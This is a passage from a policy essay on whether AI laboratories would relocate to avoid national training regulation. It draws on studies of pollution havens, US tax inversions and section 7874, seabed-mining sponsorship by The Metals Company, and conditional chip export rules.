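American air quality law is stricter in counties where the air is worse, which lets researchers test how companies respond to regulation. *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (Becker and Henderson, 2000) compared counties from 1963 to 1992 and found that the stricter status reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26 to 45 per cent. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) used the same law to test whether American multinationals moved production abroad. It compared companies by how many of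 their plants faced the stricter rules and found that regulation raised their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. The extra investment did not go disproportionately to developing countries.

The difference between the two results fits the model, because a new plant costs little more to build in the next county, while moving production to another country costs a lot.

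Averages can also hide large effects in a few industries. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution costs had risen most. In the 20 industries most affected by regulation, the change in net imports attributed to regulation equaled more than half of the total growth in trade.

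AI training is easier to move than a steel mill, and the finished model can be sent across a border in hours at almost no cost. A territorial rule on training would therefore probably have a larger foreign effect than the one Hanna measured, and the county result may be closer. These studies are much weaker evidence of how any particular laboratory would behave, because they average over hundreds of companies. Frontier training involves perhaps ten, and the departure of one could matter more than all the others staying.

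None of them tests a nationality rule. For that the nearest evidence comes from tax.

### What tax inversions say about nationality rules

Until 2018, the United States taxed companies incorporated there on their profits worldwide, usually when they brought the money home. A company could escape much of this tax through an inversion, in which it became the subsidiary of a new parent incorporated abroad. Ingersoll-Rand, an industrial manufacturer, became a Bermuda company at the end of 2001 but kept its head office in New Jersey.

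Voget (2011), in *Relocation of Headquarters and International Taxation*, compared 140 multinationals from several countries that had moved their headquarters with about 1,900 that had not. He estimated that raising the home country's tax on repatriated profits by ten percentage points would increase the share of companies that moved by 2.2 points, or about a third. Moves were also more common from countries that taxed parents on certain profits of their foreign subsidiaries. Making parent companies answer for a subsidiary's training run would use the same legal technique, so it might also lead some companies to move. Even so, more than nine in ten companies in the sample stayed.

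The American response is the best-known example of an exit rule. Since 2004, under section 7874 of the tax code, the United States has continued to tax an inverted company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the new parent. Groups with substantial business in the new country are exempt, which since 2012 has meant having a quarter of their staff, assets and income there. Companies adapted by merging with smaller foreign ones, so that the old shareholders' stake fell below the limit. The Treasury tightened the rules again in April 2016, and within two days Pfizer abandoned its merger with the Irish-based company Allergan, worth about $160 billion.

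Then in 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent and stopped taxing most foreign profits when companies brought them home. Inversions became rare. In the model, the exit rule raised the cost of moving and the tax cut lowered the cost of staying, but it is hard to say how much each contributed to the decline.

An AI company would probably find it harder to leave than inverted companies did. An inverted company kept its staff and its American customers, and saved tax every year. A laboratory could do the same only if A's statute defined its companies purely by where they are incorporated. If the statute also counted companies managed from A, the managers would have to move for the company to escape the rule.

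Copying section 7874 of the US tax code into an AI statute would be awkward. A could treat a company that has left as its own for, say, five years if the same shareholders still owned most of it. The United States can do this for tax partly because the company usually has offices and customers there. But B would regard the company as its own national, and a large data centre in B might well count as substantial business there, which would exempt the company under a rule like section 7874.

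A has a stronger legal basis for regulating the departure itself. A laboratory that moves has to take its model weights and code out of A, and A can require a licence for that export on the basis of territory alone. The United States created an export classification for the weights of some advanced models in January 2025 but never enforced it. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed it. The Commerce Department could still send a company an individual order, as it did to Anthropic in June.

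People are harder to keep in the country, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, with narrow exceptions. The nationality rule would still apply to A's citizens after they left, but not to foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the staff at many laboratories. There seems to be no study of whether AI researchers have emigrated because of regulation. If a company's most valuable people are mainly foreigners with job offers elsewhere, the 900 in the model is too high.

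### How seabed miners choose a state

In deep-seabed mining, companies already choose which state will regulate them. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a state party to sponsor it. The sponsor has to pass laws and supervise the company. In practice, a company can qualify by forming a subsidiary in the sponsoring state. In 2011, the tribunal that advises on these rules warned against sponsoring states "of convenience" and held that rich and poor sponsors have the same general duties.

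The Metals Company, incorporated in Canada, obtained its exploration contracts through subsidiaries in Nauru (now officially Naoero) and Tonga. The authority has still not agreed on rules for commercial mining. In April 2025 the company instead applied for a permit from the United States, which never joined the convention and has had its own seabed law since 1980. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) explains that only American citizens and companies can get a permit under that law, so the application came from an American subsidiary, TMC USA.

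The American government encouraged the move. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, allowed companies to apply for exploration and mining together. TMC USA applied again the next day. The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026) says that TMC USA raised its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Part of this area overlaps with those that the Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries hold under their contracts with the authority. Three other companies have applied for exploration licences.

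By November 2026, The Metals Company expected a decision on its US seabed mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* quotes a more cautious NOAA official, who promised at an industry conference that the first mining permit would come within 12 months.

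Under Article 139, each party must ensure that its nationals, and companies that they effectively control, follow the convention's seabed rules. Canada is a party, so it arguably has a duty to restrain a Canadian company that mines through an American subsidiary, but it does not seem to have tried. Legal 500 warns that companies mining under American permits could face legal trouble in other countries, which may put off some partners and buyers.

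This is discouraging for an AI treaty, since one company changed its regulator by registering a subsidiary, without having to move its ships or most of its staff, and a treaty clause that covered control did not prevent it. But this is one company in an industry that has not yet begun commercial mining. A miner also needs more from its new state than an AI company would, because without some government's permit it would struggle to persuade banks and buyers that it owns the minerals. A laboratory needs only a place where nobody forbids the training run, so it would have more countries to choose from.

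The Metals Company left two small sponsor states for the United States, which offered a faster procedure and political support. An AI treaty could probably survive a few small countries with lax laws if they had no chips of their own. It would be in much more trouble if the United States or China stayed outside it.

### Chip exports with conditions, and more members

Nearly every frontier developer outside China needs chips that a few states control. Belfield suggests two ways to use this dependence. A government could let a company accumulate large numbers of chips only if the company accepted regulation, and his proposed Secure Chips Agreement would apply a similar condition to countries. Under that agreement, B could not attract laboratories by having no law, because it would then get no new chips for them to use.

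Governments have attached conditions to chips before, but none of those conditions has so far required a law on training. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which offered chip access to destinations that accepted certain safety and security measures. Industry and allied governments protested, and by May the new administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* covers a narrower case from January 2026. Licences for certain chips to China became possible if American supply was sufficient, an independent American laboratory tested the chips, and the buyer had checks on its customers and on remote use.

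Companies plan data centres over years, but the Diffusion Rule lasted about four months. A condition that the next administration can drop will have little effect on where companies build. Writing the condition into the treaty would make it more durable, though members could still withdraw.

The November 2026 rule would need one change before it could support a treaty. Because its target is China, it exempts users headquartered in the United States from the licences for the five named countries. An American laboratory that moved its training to Malaysia to avoid an American licensing law could therefore keep receiving chips there. A treaty version would have to depend on whether the training run was licensed, whatever the customer's nationality.

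Chip conditions work only as long as B can't buy elsewhere. Huawei's chips are the obvious alternative, though the size of the Horinger centre suggests they are not yet a full substitute. B would have almost nowhere else to buy chips if China joined the treaty and applied the same condition, but it might be able to buy from Huawei if China stayed out.

If three more states in the model, each with customers worth 2,000, joined A and adopted all three rules, leaving openly would cost the company 9,150 instead of 3,150, and it would have three fewer places to go. Which states join matters more than how many do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that only a few countries have the computing, energy and skilled people for frontier training, which suggests that a treaty could start with a short list of members.

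But the list can grow quickly. Johor's contracted capacity rose almost sixfold in under three years, mostly with foreign chips and foreign customers, and Malaysia did not need its own frontier laboratory to achieve this. A country in Malaysia's position would have a good reason to stay outside the treaty and host other countries' laboratories, unless it had to join to get the chips.
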